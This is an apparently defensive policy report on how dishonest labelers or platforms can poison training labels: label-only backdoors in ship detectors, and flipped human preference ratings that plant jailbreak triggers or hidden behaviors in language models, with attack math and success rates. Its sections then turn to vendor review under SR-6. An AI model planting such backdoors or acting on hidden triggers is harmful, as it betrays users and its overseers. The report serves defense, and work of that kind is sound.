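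How much a shifted box matters depends on the ship's shape and what the detector is for. If a ship is 100 pixels long and 20 wide, a box shifted 10 pixels along its length still overlaps the correct one by 0.82 on the 0-to-1 scale used for proposed boxes. Shifting the box 10 pixels across the ship's width instead reduces the overlap to 0.33. An analyst can still count ships in a port with boxes that far off, but the error may be too large for a system that passes on coordinates. Zhao and colleagues deleted boxes and changed classes in their experiments but didn't move any boxes, so their results don't show how well an attack through misplaced boxes would work.

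### A backdoor made from labels alone

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and labeling those images with the class they want the model to predict. A labeler can't add the trigger, but Jha and colleagues showed that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor. Their attack, FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison"), works on models trained on clean images, which researchers had considered safe from backdoors.

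FLIP works because training uses an example only to calculate a correction to the weights, and quite different examples can produce similar corrections. The attacker first trains a private model with an ordinary backdoor and records how its weights change. The attacker then searches for wrong labels on the untouched images that would change a new model's weights in nearly the same way. When the buyer trains on the untouched images with these labels, the resulting model behaves much like the attacker's, although none of its training images contains the trigger.

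An attacker who chooses which images to mislabel needs fewer wrong labels. When Jha and colleagues instead relabeled random images from the class they wanted to disguise, they needed roughly ten times as many.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as trucks, deer and dogs. The aim was to make the model classify trucks as deer whenever the trigger was present. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have more classes, and ResNet and VGG are families of image networks. The table shows how often the model put images with the trigger in the class the attacker wanted.

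| Training images | Network | Trigger | 300 labels changed | 1,500 labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Faint wave pattern over the image | 54.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Black-and-white patch in each corner | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Three altered pixels | 6.0% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Faint wave pattern | 9.2% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Faint wave pattern | 24.7% | 95.2% |
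| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Faint wave pattern | 31.6% | 57.0% |

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the main result by training their own models with 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels changed, or 3%. When the wave pattern was present, the models classified 99.7% of trucks as deer, compared with 0.1% for a model trained on correct labels. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.57% to 89.47%. For trucks and deer, they used the wrong labels that the original team had released. They generated new wrong labels for three other pairs of classes and reached success rates between 94.4% and 99.4% on those pairs.

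Dey and Islam did not replicate the result for a second trigger, a corner patch. They reached only 32.4%, against a published 99.9%. However, they put the patch in one corner, while the original team used all four, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the published figure.

The attack is also easier to detect than the 3% figure suggests. In the replication, 1,297 of the 1,500 wrong labels fell on trucks, which is about 26% of the truck images. The model still recognizes ordinary trucks because most of their labels are right. But a reviewer who checked 100 random truck images would find about 26 wrong labels. Dey and Islam also tested automatic ways to find wrong labels before training.

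Jha and colleagues examined a related risk, in which one model supplies the labels for training another. An ordinary backdoor in the first model barely transferred to the second, which gave the attacker's answer for only 0.2% of images with the trigger. A version of FLIP adapted to this situation did transfer the backdoor. It relied on soft labels, which give a probability for every class and therefore give an attacker more to manipulate than a single answer does. In the ship-image program, a person confirms one class per image, so this version would not carry over directly. It could if the program skipped that confirmation and trained on the proposing model's probabilities.

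### A trigger made of real objects

*BadDet* (2022) describes backdoors that make an object detector report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or misclassify one object or every object in the image. But its attacks add a trigger to the training images, which a labeler can't do.

Zhao and colleagues used an arrangement of ordinary objects as the trigger. In their main example, the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. They selected 1,779 of 118,287 training photographs, about 1.5%, and either deleted the person's box or changed its class to "stop sign". The detector then overlooked people under umbrellas or reported them as stop signs. To test this outside the benchmark, they filmed nine videos with 17,100 frames in different light, from all sides and at distances from 1 to 17 meters. They report success rates above 95%, even as the people and umbrellas moved.

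This attack doesn't need a search like FLIP's, because the trigger already appears in the training images and wrong labels can tie it directly to the wrong answer. It is close to targeted mislabeling of a situation. However, the collection must contain enough scenes with the trigger, and the attack worked only when more than 0.9% of the images had wrong labels. Each image in the ship-image program shows one ship, so an arrangement of two ships could not serve as a trigger there.

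### Deceiving the source of the labels

An outsider can also corrupt labels without doing any labeling. Developers of machine-learning malware detectors often use the verdicts of antivirus programs as training labels. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited differences in how the two kinds of software analyze files. They made small changes to files that reversed the antivirus verdict but left the files almost the same to the detector being trained.

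One study trained eight malware detectors on labels from 13 antivirus programs. For each of 60 target files, altered files made up 0.06% of the training data. The detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average, although the targets were unaltered. Performance on other files barely changed. Even with the best of six defenses, the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time.

Vetting labelers would not have prevented this, because the labeling source did not falsify its verdict. A military counterpart would be a navy that disguises its ships so that labelers, or the model that proposes labels, misidentify them. The comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues could submit a file and see the verdict, while a foreign navy normally can't see how its ships were labeled. But if the model that proposes labels is publicly available, the navy can test disguises on its own copy.

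### How far the results carry over to military detectors

The table applies three of the attacks to the ship-image program, assuming that 50,000 images show warships. It also assumes that FLIP's figures hold for satellite images, which nobody has shown.

| Attack | Wrong labels needed | Who could enter them | What a test with correct labels would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel all warships as cargo ships | Over 25,000 | Platform administrator, data engineer, or more than half of the labelers | Warship recall collapses |
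| Mislabel one class of frigate | Over 2,500 | The same people, or three specialists if specialists share the frigates | Warship recall drops somewhat |
| FLIP backdoor | About 15,000 | Platform administrator or data engineer | Accuracy is about 3 points lower |

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and show one centered object, whereas satellite images are far larger and a ship may fill only a small part of one. Dey and Islam say they have no evidence about larger images or other networks, and the original results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary photographs and full object detectors, so larger images don't by themselves rule out a label-only backdoor, at least when the trigger is already in the data.

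FLIP works best when the attacker has all the training images. Jha and colleagues found that it weakens gradually as the attacker knows less of the data, and that knowing the data matters more than knowing the network. Labels designed for one ResNet still had a 98% success rate on another. The rate was only 40% when the buyer started from a large pretrained model and trained just its last layer, and military programs may well start from pretrained models. The 15,000 wrong labels equal the entire output of six labelers, but six labelers assigned random images would not have all the images FLIP selects. Reviewers would also see about a tenth of the wrong labels. The platform administrator can avoid both problems by changing labels after the review.

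The wave-pattern trigger that Dey and Islam replicated alters 951 of the 1,024 pixels in a picture, which a ship's crew can't do. Someone would have to edit the satellite image after capture, and a person with that access has simpler ways to hide a ship. A pattern painted on a deck would be more like the three-pixel trigger, for which FLIP reached only 29.9%. Using an arrangement of real objects as the trigger avoids this problem, and so does targeted mislabeling, which needs no trigger beyond the frigate's own appearance.

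For these reasons, targeted mislabeling is probably the more realistic threat from labelers, and a FLIP backdoor is mainly a concern with people who control the whole label file. The two attacks also show up differently in tests. If the 10,000 test images have the same mix as the training images, about 1,000 show warships and 100 of those show the frigate. A detector that misses every frigate might have a warship recall of 85% instead of 95%. The office would notice a problem, but could trace it to the frigate only if the test set recorded each ship's type. The rare landing ship would probably appear in one test image or none, so the office would learn almost nothing about it from such a test.

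The only sign of a backdoor would be slightly lower accuracy. The office has no model trained on correct labels to compare with, so it might conclude that the task is hard.

### Whether it has happened

All of these results come from researchers who attacked models they had trained themselves. They show what a saboteur could do, but none establishes that a labeler has ever sabotaged a military model.

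The lack of public cases is weak evidence that this kind of sabotage hasn't happened. A deliberately wrong label looks like a mistake, and a military that discovered sabotage would probably keep it secret. But a security company that tells a program office such attacks are common should be able to name one. For now, the office can't estimate the probability from past cases, so it has to decide how much protection it needs based on how much harm a missed ship would do and what it would cost to make the attack harder.

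## How wrong ratings affect language models

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a labeler, called a rater, thinks is better. An expert can't check it the way they can usually check the label on a ship in a satellite image, because the ship belongs to one class. Raters' choices influence how a language model writes, what it leaves out and what it refuses to do.

Military buyers need such labels too, since NGA's Sequoia contract also covers models that process language. Suppose the program office from the ship example also wants a model that summarizes each day's reports about a foreign harbor.

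### From a choice to a trained model

The office would normally start with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from example answers. Tuning it on preference labels then takes four steps:

1. The model writes two summaries of the same reports. Summary A says that a frigate left port and that one source disputes this. Summary B leaves out the dispute and reads more smoothly.
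2. A rater chooses A or B.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, to thousands of such choices.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater chooses A:

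P(A) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a probability of 0.73. A rater who honestly chooses A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while one who dishonestly chooses B pushes them together with a strength of 0.73, almost three times as hard. The same arithmetic gave the wrong ship label such a strong effect, and here it applies at step 3.

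When raters compare many similar pairs, training adjusts the gap between the scores until the formula's prediction matches the share of raters who chose each option. If 80 of 100 raters choose the careful summary, a saboteur has to flip 31 votes to put the other one ahead. If the honest vote is 55 to 45, flipping six votes is enough.

Step 4 can magnify a narrow result. In theory, the best language model under the penalty multiplies its original odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose τ is 0.1, a common setting, and the model was equally likely to write either summary. A vote of 55 to 45 makes it write the careful one 88% of the time. Ten flipped votes reduce that to 12%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and a real model can write far more than two summaries, but the example shows why wrong ratings most easily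 change a model's behavior on questions that divide honest raters.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on raters' choices. The ideal result is the same, but a flipped choice affects the language model directly.

### Finding the fewest flips

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated raters who also wrote prompts, added a secret word to those prompts and chose the harmful answers. Corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to mislead the reward model, but changing the final language model took about 5%.

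Most raters can't write the prompts, so Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can change only which of two given answers is preferred. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* examines how few preferences the attacker would have to flip to produce a reward model picked in advance.

In their calculation, a reward model scores an answer by multiplying the several thousand numbers that represent it, called features, by weights and adding up the results. For each pair of answers, only the difference between their features matters. If the features stay fixed during training, raters' choices affect the reward model only through a sum of these differences, so two sets of choices with the same sum produce the same model. An attacker can therefore take a set of flipped choices that works and look for a smaller set with the same sum. If length were the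 only feature, flipping the choice for one pair whose answers differ by 300 words would have the same effect as flipping it for three pairs that differ by 100 words each.

In symbols, the attacker solves

minimize Σ|ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1

θ_O contains the probability, for each pair, that an honest rater chooses the first answer, and θ_A contains the probabilities under the original attack. Φ contains the feature differences, and ζ is the change the attacker will make. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The solution contains fractions, and rounding them to whole flips makes the attack slightly less exact.

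To test the method, Kusaka and colleagues began with an existing attack that flips 5% of the choices to make a model's answers longer. They reduced the number of flips and trained three language models with DPO on both versions.

| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | +44% | +40% |
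| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2 7B | 10.6% | +29% | +29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2 13B | 8.2% | +25% | +37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | +55% | +27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2 7B | 29.8% | +108% | +87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2 13B | 20.0% | +163% | +127% |

The savings are moderate, and on HH-RLHF the attack lost some of its effect. There were no savings on a third dataset of only 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than there were training pairs and few sets of choices had the same sum.

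Even with the largest reduction, an attacker would still have to flip about 5,600 pairs in HH-RLHF, more than the entire output of two raters who handle 2,500 pairs each. Like FLIP, the method suits someone who controls the whole file better than a rater. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes this case, in which the platform that handles the data finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses them before training.

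The same mathematics can help a defender by showing the minimum number of labels an attacker would need to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target. It uses a simplified model in which each flip has a fixed effect throughout training, and the attacks it tested on real preferences flipped 7 of 50 pairs and 10 of 401. A program office can't yet get such a guarantee for a full language model.

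### Results on newer models

The effect of flipped ratings depends heavily on the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), flipping 2% of the pairs made the smallest model they tested, Qwen3 1.7B, comply every time. With a separate reward model, flipping even 5% had no meaningful effect. The researchers also added the phrase to the prompts, which someone who only chooses between answers can't do.

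When Sanderson and colleagues used a separate reward model, neither flipping ratings nor corrupting the example answers used earlier in training succeeded alone, but combining them did. Under DPO, corrupting 0.5% of the examples that teach a model to refuse reduced the share of ratings that had to be flipped to 1% or less. This matters for contracts because one vendor may supply both the example answers and the ratings. A buyer who tests each training stage separately could find no problem in either and still end up with a compromised model.

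A model can also learn a bad preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favored the attacker's answers. After DPO, a Pythia model gave the bad answer a higher probability than the good one in 98.7% of cases, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But the preference only partially affected the answers the models wrote. Evaluators should therefore read what a model writes as well as check which of two prepared answers it ranks higher.

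Adding honest ratings may do little to dilute dishonest ones, just as correct labels on other ships didn't protect the frigate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote answers up or down but can't edit them. Before the attack, a 7-billion-parameter model chose false financial news in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training on 100 malicious votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so in 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes on unrelated questions don't cancel the malicious ones.

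The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For invented facts, it took 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000 to get false answers 16% of the time. However, 200 malicious votes out of 2,000 were enough to make the model write insecure computer code in 60% of cases. Perhaps it is easier to make a model favor something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new falsehood. If so, an attacker could more practically get the model to leave a dispute out of the harbor summaries than to insert a fictitious ship.

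Software that replaces some human raters can still pass on wrong ratings if it learned from people. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model learned from human choices and then rated answers for a larger one. As the share of flipped choices about harmlessness rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model became steadily more harmful.

All these experiments simulated dishonest raters, mostly by reversing choices in public datasets. The models were also small by commercial standards, with up to 13 billion weights for Kusaka and colleagues, 8 billion for Sanderson and colleagues and 7 billion for Hillel and colleagues. Rando and Tramèr found no clear sign that larger reward models resist better, but they compared only two sizes. None of the studies used a military task, so their percentages show what is possible but shouldn't be used as safety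 thresholds.

### Why a dishonest rating can pass for an opinion

A labeler who marks a destroyer as a cargo ship makes a mistake that others can prove. But a rater who prefers a smoother summary of harbor activity can defend the choice by saying that commanders need short texts, and many honest officers would agree. If the rater chooses this way whenever a source disputes a ship's movements, the model may learn to hide uncertainty, even though each choice is defensible.

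Honest preferences are also noisy. Rando and Tramèr's reward model, trained on uncorrupted data, agreed with the human choice in only 73% of test pairs, which they considered a very strong result. If an office compared each rater's choices with those of such a model, a saboteur who reversed 50 of 2,500 choices would lower their agreement rate by about 0.9 percentage points, about as much as an honest rater's rate varies by chance. If those 50 choices all concerned one harbor, they could still determine how the language model describes it.

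Raters can show the same pattern in their ratings without colluding. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can change what paid raters reward, and that shared conditions can shift their choices in the same direction. For example, a tired team on a tight quota might all favor short answers. An investigator could mistake this for a coordinated attack, and it could do similar damage to the model.

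Statistical methods can sometimes detect bad raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested one such method on ratings of the notes that users add to posts on the social network X. In the test, 1,000 of the 172,780 people with at least 50 ratings each had their ratings replaced with partisan, random or always-favorable ones. The method scored a randomly chosen corrupted rater worse than a randomly chosen honest one about 96% of the time. Because the corrupted raters misbehaved consistently and didn't coordinate, the result suggests that the method could help catch careless raters, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would catch someone who rates honestly except on one subject.

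A program can make dishonest ratings easier to demonstrate by asking narrower questions. For example, instead of asking which summary is better, which is a matter of opinion, it can ask whether either summary leaves out a disputed report, which another person can check. People still have to judge how much an omission matters compared with clarity.

### Commissioned and inherited ratings

The comparison below is between a program that commissions its own ratings and one that adopts a finished commercial model. It assumes that the first program's contract gives it full access to the ratings, and that the commercial developer doesn't disclose its own.

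| | Commissioned ratings | Inherited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated | The program can require names or stable worker numbers | Unknown, and possibly includes members of the public |
| Prompts and instructions | The program writes or approves them | The developer chose them for its own purposes |
| A suspicious choice | Another person can rate the pair again | The program can't see the choice |
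| After a finding | Remove the ratings and retrain | Ask the developer to act, restrict the model's use or replace it |
| What a saboteur knows | The prompts may reveal the military purpose | Probably not which military program will use the model |

Ratings commissioned for a military program are easier to inspect than a commercial developer's, but they are also easier to target. A program might collect only 5,000 pairs, all on military subjects, and one rater could make 5% of those choices, or 250, in a few days. A commercial developer's raters produce far more data on far more subjects, and most of them have no reason to think about a foreign harbor. However, Hillel and colleagues' result suggests that developers should not rely on volume alone, and they note that developers often train on votes from ordinary users as well as paid raters.

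A program that commissions ratings can have different people write the prompts and rate the answers, a protection Rando and Tramèr suggest. It can also calculate for which pairs of answers a flipped rating would do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate this from how much the two answers differ, without knowing whether anyone flipped the rating. Their defense removes the most influential pairs or gives them less weight, which also loses some honest information. The defense relies on the same simplified model as their attack. A program with enough expert time could instead have its own analysts rate those pairs again.

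When the program inherits ratings, it can test only the model's behavior. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 deliberately corrupted models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for researchers who want to find hidden triggers without seeing the training data. Those researchers have the models' weights, but a program that uses a commercial model through the developer's online service may not, and can only send prompts and read the answers.

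Many programs will probably start from a commercial model and tune it on their own ratings. This can help, since Sanderson and colleagues found that honest preference training almost completely suppressed a hidden behavior planted earlier. But they conclude that the training deactivates the behavior rather than removing it, and a small number of flipped choices was enough to bring it back. A good test result after the program's own tuning therefore doesn't show that the commercial model was clean, and the program should repeat the test whenever it tunes the model on new ratings.

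## Assessing a labeling vendor under SR-6

Tests of a finished model can miss a rare ship or a hidden behavior, so a program office also needs to examine the labeling vendor, preferably before labeling begins. SR-6, the federal control that requires this examination, covers suppliers of every kind, so the office has to work out for itself what to ask a labeling company.

### What SR-6 requires

SR-6, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-6 Supplier Assessments And Reviews*, requires an organization to assess and review the supply-chain risks of its suppliers and contractors, and of the systems, components and services they provide. The organization sets the interval. Labeling is a service, so SR-6 covers a labeling vendor even if its staff never touch the finished detector.

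NIST's discussion of the control says that a review includes:

- the supplier's processes for security and for managing its own supply chain
- foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which means that a foreign party can affect the company's decisions, for example through shares, loans or board seats
- how well the supplier can assess the companies below it

The organization can do the review itself or hire an independent third party. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-6 Mappings* reproduces the rest of the discussion, which suggests watching public sources for signs of stolen information, leaks, counterfeits and poor quality control. Agencies may also share their findings where the rules allow it. Sharing could save work because a few vendors serve several agencies, but a good review of a vendor's US office provides little information about its overseas subcontractor.

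The same page links SR-6 to attacks such as tampered programs and altered system images. The closest its discussion comes to mentioning wrong labels is "poor quality control." SR-6 also sets no minimum standard for vendors to meet, so an office could arguably comply by sending the vendor a questionnaire about passwords and filing the answers, without learning who labels its images.

An optional addition, SR-6(1), also requires the organization to analyze or test the parts of the supply chain that it names, including processes and people, according to Cloudaware's *SR-6(1) Supplier Assessments and Reviews*. For a labeling job, these could be the label files, the way the vendor assigns and reviews images, and the people who can change a label. NIST's baselines don't include SR-6(1), so the office has to add it itself.

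### Which systems need it

SR-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Under NIST's rules, the highest of a system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability determines its baseline. The ship-image program's integrity rating should be at least moderate, because a wrong label can make the detector miss a warship. An official who thinks only about leaks might rate the system low because anyone can buy its images, and SR-6 would then not apply.

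DoD selects its controls from CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems that it also applies to its other systems. The office should therefore check the SR-6 entry there rather than rely on NIST's baseline.

The office can use FedRAMP's minimum for how often to review a vendor. FedRAMP is the federal program that approves cloud services, and Cloudaware's *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews (M)(H)* lists that minimum as once a year. FedRAMP also requires cloud companies to make sure their suppliers follow SP 800-171 or a similar framework. SP 800-171 protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), mainly against disclosure, so a vendor can meet it and still deliver wrong labels.

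In a January draft outline of its planned control overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes two supply-chain controls: SR-4, on recording where components and data come from, and SR-11, on detecting counterfeit components. The outline leaves out SR-6, and this omission may give the impression that SR-6 doesn't matter for AI.

NIST probably left SR-6 out of the outline because it assumes the organization already has the moderate baseline in place, which includes SR-6. That can't be the only reason, because the outline lists AC-6, on limiting access rights, and marks it as part of the same baseline. NIST also calls its list incomplete. The outline's two examples, predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants, may also have played a role. In both, the organization updates the model with later outcomes, such as whether a machine needed repair, so it has little need for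 hired labelers.

SR-6 still applies to a moderate-impact AI system, but NIST's January outline has no guidance on applying it to a labeling vendor. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the end of June 2026, but on October 20 its project page still had only the outline.

### What federal guidance says about labeled data

DoD's tailoring guide for AI cybersecurity (DoD, 2025) is more specific, listing SR-6 as a priority for both the model and the infrastructure that runs it. It lists SR-6(1) only under infrastructure, although labels affect the model. The guide leaves the choice of controls to each program, so the office can also apply SR-6(1) to the labeling work.

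The guide says that changed labels can plant a hidden weakness, but it describes an attacker who first gains access to the training environment. The protections it recommends, such as identity checks, encryption and control over system settings, are suited to stopping that attacker rather than a labeler, who can change labels without breaking in.

Other parts of the guide are more useful here. DoD wants programs to hold suppliers to the same security standards they follow and to collect documents on the origin and reliability of their data. It also wants programs to include a model's source and training background in the evidence for the authorization to operate. The SR-6 findings on the labeling vendor belong in that evidence, where the authorizing official will see them even if the vendor's software is outside the system's boundary.

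NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mentions labeling only in passing. Several of its recommendations still help:

- The person who changes a dataset should sign the change digitally. This includes the human ratings that developers use to train language models.
- A permanent log should record every change, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed.
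- The buyer should check a dataset before taking it in and consider requiring a certificate that it contains no known compromised data.

Signatures and logs would reveal a platform administrator who changes labels after review, but not a labeler who deliberately mislabels data. The certificate wouldn't reveal that labeler either, because a vendor can sign it honestly if nobody has noticed the sabotage.

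NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the corrupted examples, which would protect the frigate only if the new data included enough correctly labeled images of it.

An outsider can make a correct label wrong by replacing the image. Some public image collections are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired web address on the list controls what appears there. NSA estimates that an effective attack on one such collection would cost about $60. If a vendor uses this kind of collection, the office should ask whether the vendor checks each download against a stored fingerprint of the original image.

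### Foreign ownership and foreign labor

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for closer government scrutiny of labeling companies. Hovde describes three dangers. Foreign competitors could invest in US labeling companies to obtain data and trade secrets. US developers could come to depend on labeling companies under a competitor's control, which could withhold or corrupt data. Those companies could also come to dominate the world market.

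To address the first danger, Hovde wants to require foreign investors in US labeling companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for security risks. She argues that CFIUS should look at the whole industry, because one small investment may seem harmless until it turns out to be part of a pattern. To address the second, she wants the Commerce Department to use its powers over foreign technology suppliers.

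She presents no case in which a foreign government had labels corrupted, so the paper shows that this is plausible, not how often it happens. Reviews of investments would also miss an important part of the problem, which is where the labelers are. Her example, Sapien, is a US and Canadian company with headquarters in San Francisco, but it employs labelers around the world, particularly in China. An SR-6 review should therefore cover where the labelers are and which government could put pressure on them, as well as who owns the company.

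The office has to specify where the labelers work as well as where the data is processed and stored. Control SA-9(8) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* restricts data processing and storage to facilities under US jurisdiction, but a labeler abroad could still view an image stored on a server in Virginia.

Sherman sees less need for change. He finds that existing practices, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, can deal with many risks to AI data. But he makes exceptions for backdoors and for poisoned training data, which needs filtering that those practices don't provide. He also recommends checking who owns a supplier and how easily someone could influence it. So he and Hovde are closer on labels than they first appear. The office can rely largely on ordinary security reviews for leaks, but it needs additional questions and tests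 for wrong labels.

### Scope and questions

The review should cover every person, company and tool on the supply-chain map that can set or change a label, including subcontractors, the platform and the model that proposes labels. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), NIST's guide to the subject, advises agencies to look for single points of failure among prime contractors and the companies below them. In labeling, a single point of failure is a person whose decision nobody else checks.

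They also advise agencies to find out how a supplier protects the integrity of its products and to require prime contractors to pass security duties down to subcontractors. For a labeling vendor, the office could turn this advice into the following questions.

| Question | Evidence to request | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies and countries will the labelers work in, and how did you assess each subcontractor? | The vendor's own assessments and current staff lists | "Our subcontractors sign our code of conduct" |
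| Who owns shares, has lent you money or appoints directors? | Ownership records, loan terms and a list of directors | The name of the majority owner only |
| Who decides which images each labeler gets? | Assignment logs from an earlier job | "The system does it automatically" |
| Who can change a label after review? | A list of administrator accounts and a live demonstration | A written access policy |
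| How would you notice a labeler who is wrong about only one class? | Error rates by labeler and class | A single accuracy figure, such as 95% |
| Which outside datasets and models do you use? | Names, versions and suppliers | "Industry-leading models" |
| What security failures have you had, and what did you change afterward? | Incident reports and notices to customers | "None", without records |

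A vendor may reasonably refuse to show another customer's records. It can instead provide them with names and images removed, or run a short trial for the office and provide the records from that. The contract has to give the office the right to inspect records during the job.

Some evidence about incidents will come from the press. In 2025 the press reported on publicly accessible Scale AI documents, and in 2026 on security at Mercor, which recruits experts to train and evaluate AI models. An assessor should ask the vendor for its own account and treat such reports as leads, not findings, until records or a second source confirm them.

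An assessor next needs to know whether outsiders could only read the vendor's files or also change them. Outsiders who read the labeling instructions could learn what a customer is looking for. If they could edit the instructions, changing a single sentence could lead hundreds of honest labelers to mark frigates as cargo ships. A vendor that quickly found, reported and fixed an incident may also be less worrying than one that has no known incidents but keeps no logs.

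### Tests

The office can use SR-6(1) as a basis for checking the answers. Three tests would cover most of what a labeling vendor can get wrong, and all three can run on a pilot of perhaps 25,000 images.

The first test is whether the vendor can trace its labels. The office picks labels at random and asks for the full history of each, including the account behind every step. If 5% of labels lacked a complete history, a random sample of 60 would miss the problem about 5% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. The office should draw a separate sample for each workforce. In the ship-image program, the subcontractor produces 30% of the labels, so a joint sample of 60 would include about 18 of its labels. If a tenth of the subcontractor's labels were untraceable, the joint sample would miss all of them about 15% of the time.

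The second test examines what an administrator can do. The vendor's platform administrator changes ten finished labels while the office watches. The office then checks whether the platform kept the old labels and recorded who made the changes, and whether the delivered file differs from the one reviewers approved.

In the third, the office's own analysts relabel 500 of the subcontractor's images without seeing the original labels, which takes about eight hours at one minute per image. Suppose the subcontractor has marked every frigate as a cargo ship. Frigates make up 1% of the images, so the sample should contain about five of them, and the chance of getting none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But if honest labelers also get 5% of the images wrong, the five frigates will be mixed in with about 25 ordinary mistakes. The analysts would notice the pattern only if they sorted the errors by type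 of ship.

A saboteur can also wait until the pilot is over, so the pilot is weak evidence of anyone's intentions, even though it is good evidence of how the vendor's process works. The office should repeat the third test on later deliveries without announcing which images it will check.

### Rating the risk

Many risk ratings multiply an event's likelihood by the harm it would do. Without past cases of sabotage, the office would have to guess the likelihood. It can instead rate two things it can observe: how many people would have to act together to commit sabotage, and whether anyone else would see the result.

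| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | One person could make the detector miss an important class, and nobody else would check the labels before training |
| Moderate | Several people would have to work together, or a second person checks the labels |
| Low | Several people would have to work together, and someone outside the vendor would also check |

If the vendor can't provide the evidence, the office should rate that part of the work high risk until it can. The vendor's overall rating should be the worst rating of any part, not the average, because excellent training and locked doors don't reduce the risk from an administrator who can secretly change all 500,000 labels.

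### When to review again

A yearly review comes too late for some labeling jobs. At one minute per image, the 200 labelers in the ship-image program need about 42 hours each, roughly one working week, to label the whole collection. The first annual review would come long after the prime contractor had trained the detector. It makes more sense to review the vendor before it receives any images, again after the pilot, and once more before training. Yearly reviews are then the minimum for vendors that keep supplying labels.

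Some events should lead to a new review at any time. The numbers in the table are judgments, not legal thresholds.

| Event | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| An investor gains 10% of the shares, a board seat or access to customer data | Ownership, access to data, departures of key staff |
| The vendor adds a subcontractor or a labeling site | Everything, before the new workforce receives images |
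| The workforce grows by a quarter in a month | Checks on new staff and their error rates |
| The platform, its administrator or the proposing model changes | Tracing and the administrator test |
| A security incident occurs | Whether anyone could have changed labels or instructions |
| The program adds classes or a new military use | The ratings, because the same access could now do more harm |

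Meta's 2025 purchase of a 49% stake in Scale AI for $14 billion shows why the ownership threshold should be well below half. Hovde writes that many people in the industry saw the deal as close to an acquisition, and that some customers began to doubt Scale AI's neutrality and looked for other suppliers. A form that covered only new majority owners would have missed the deal. A FOCI check would probably have found nothing new either, because Meta is American.

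Meta's stake in Scale AI is not evidence that the company's labels got worse, and DoD has since expanded its agreement with the company. A reviewer would still want to know how much of other customers' data Meta can see, whether people who worked on military projects have left, and whether the loss of commercial customers has led to layoffs or new subcontractors. These changes in who does the work can affect the labels even if Meta has no interest in them.

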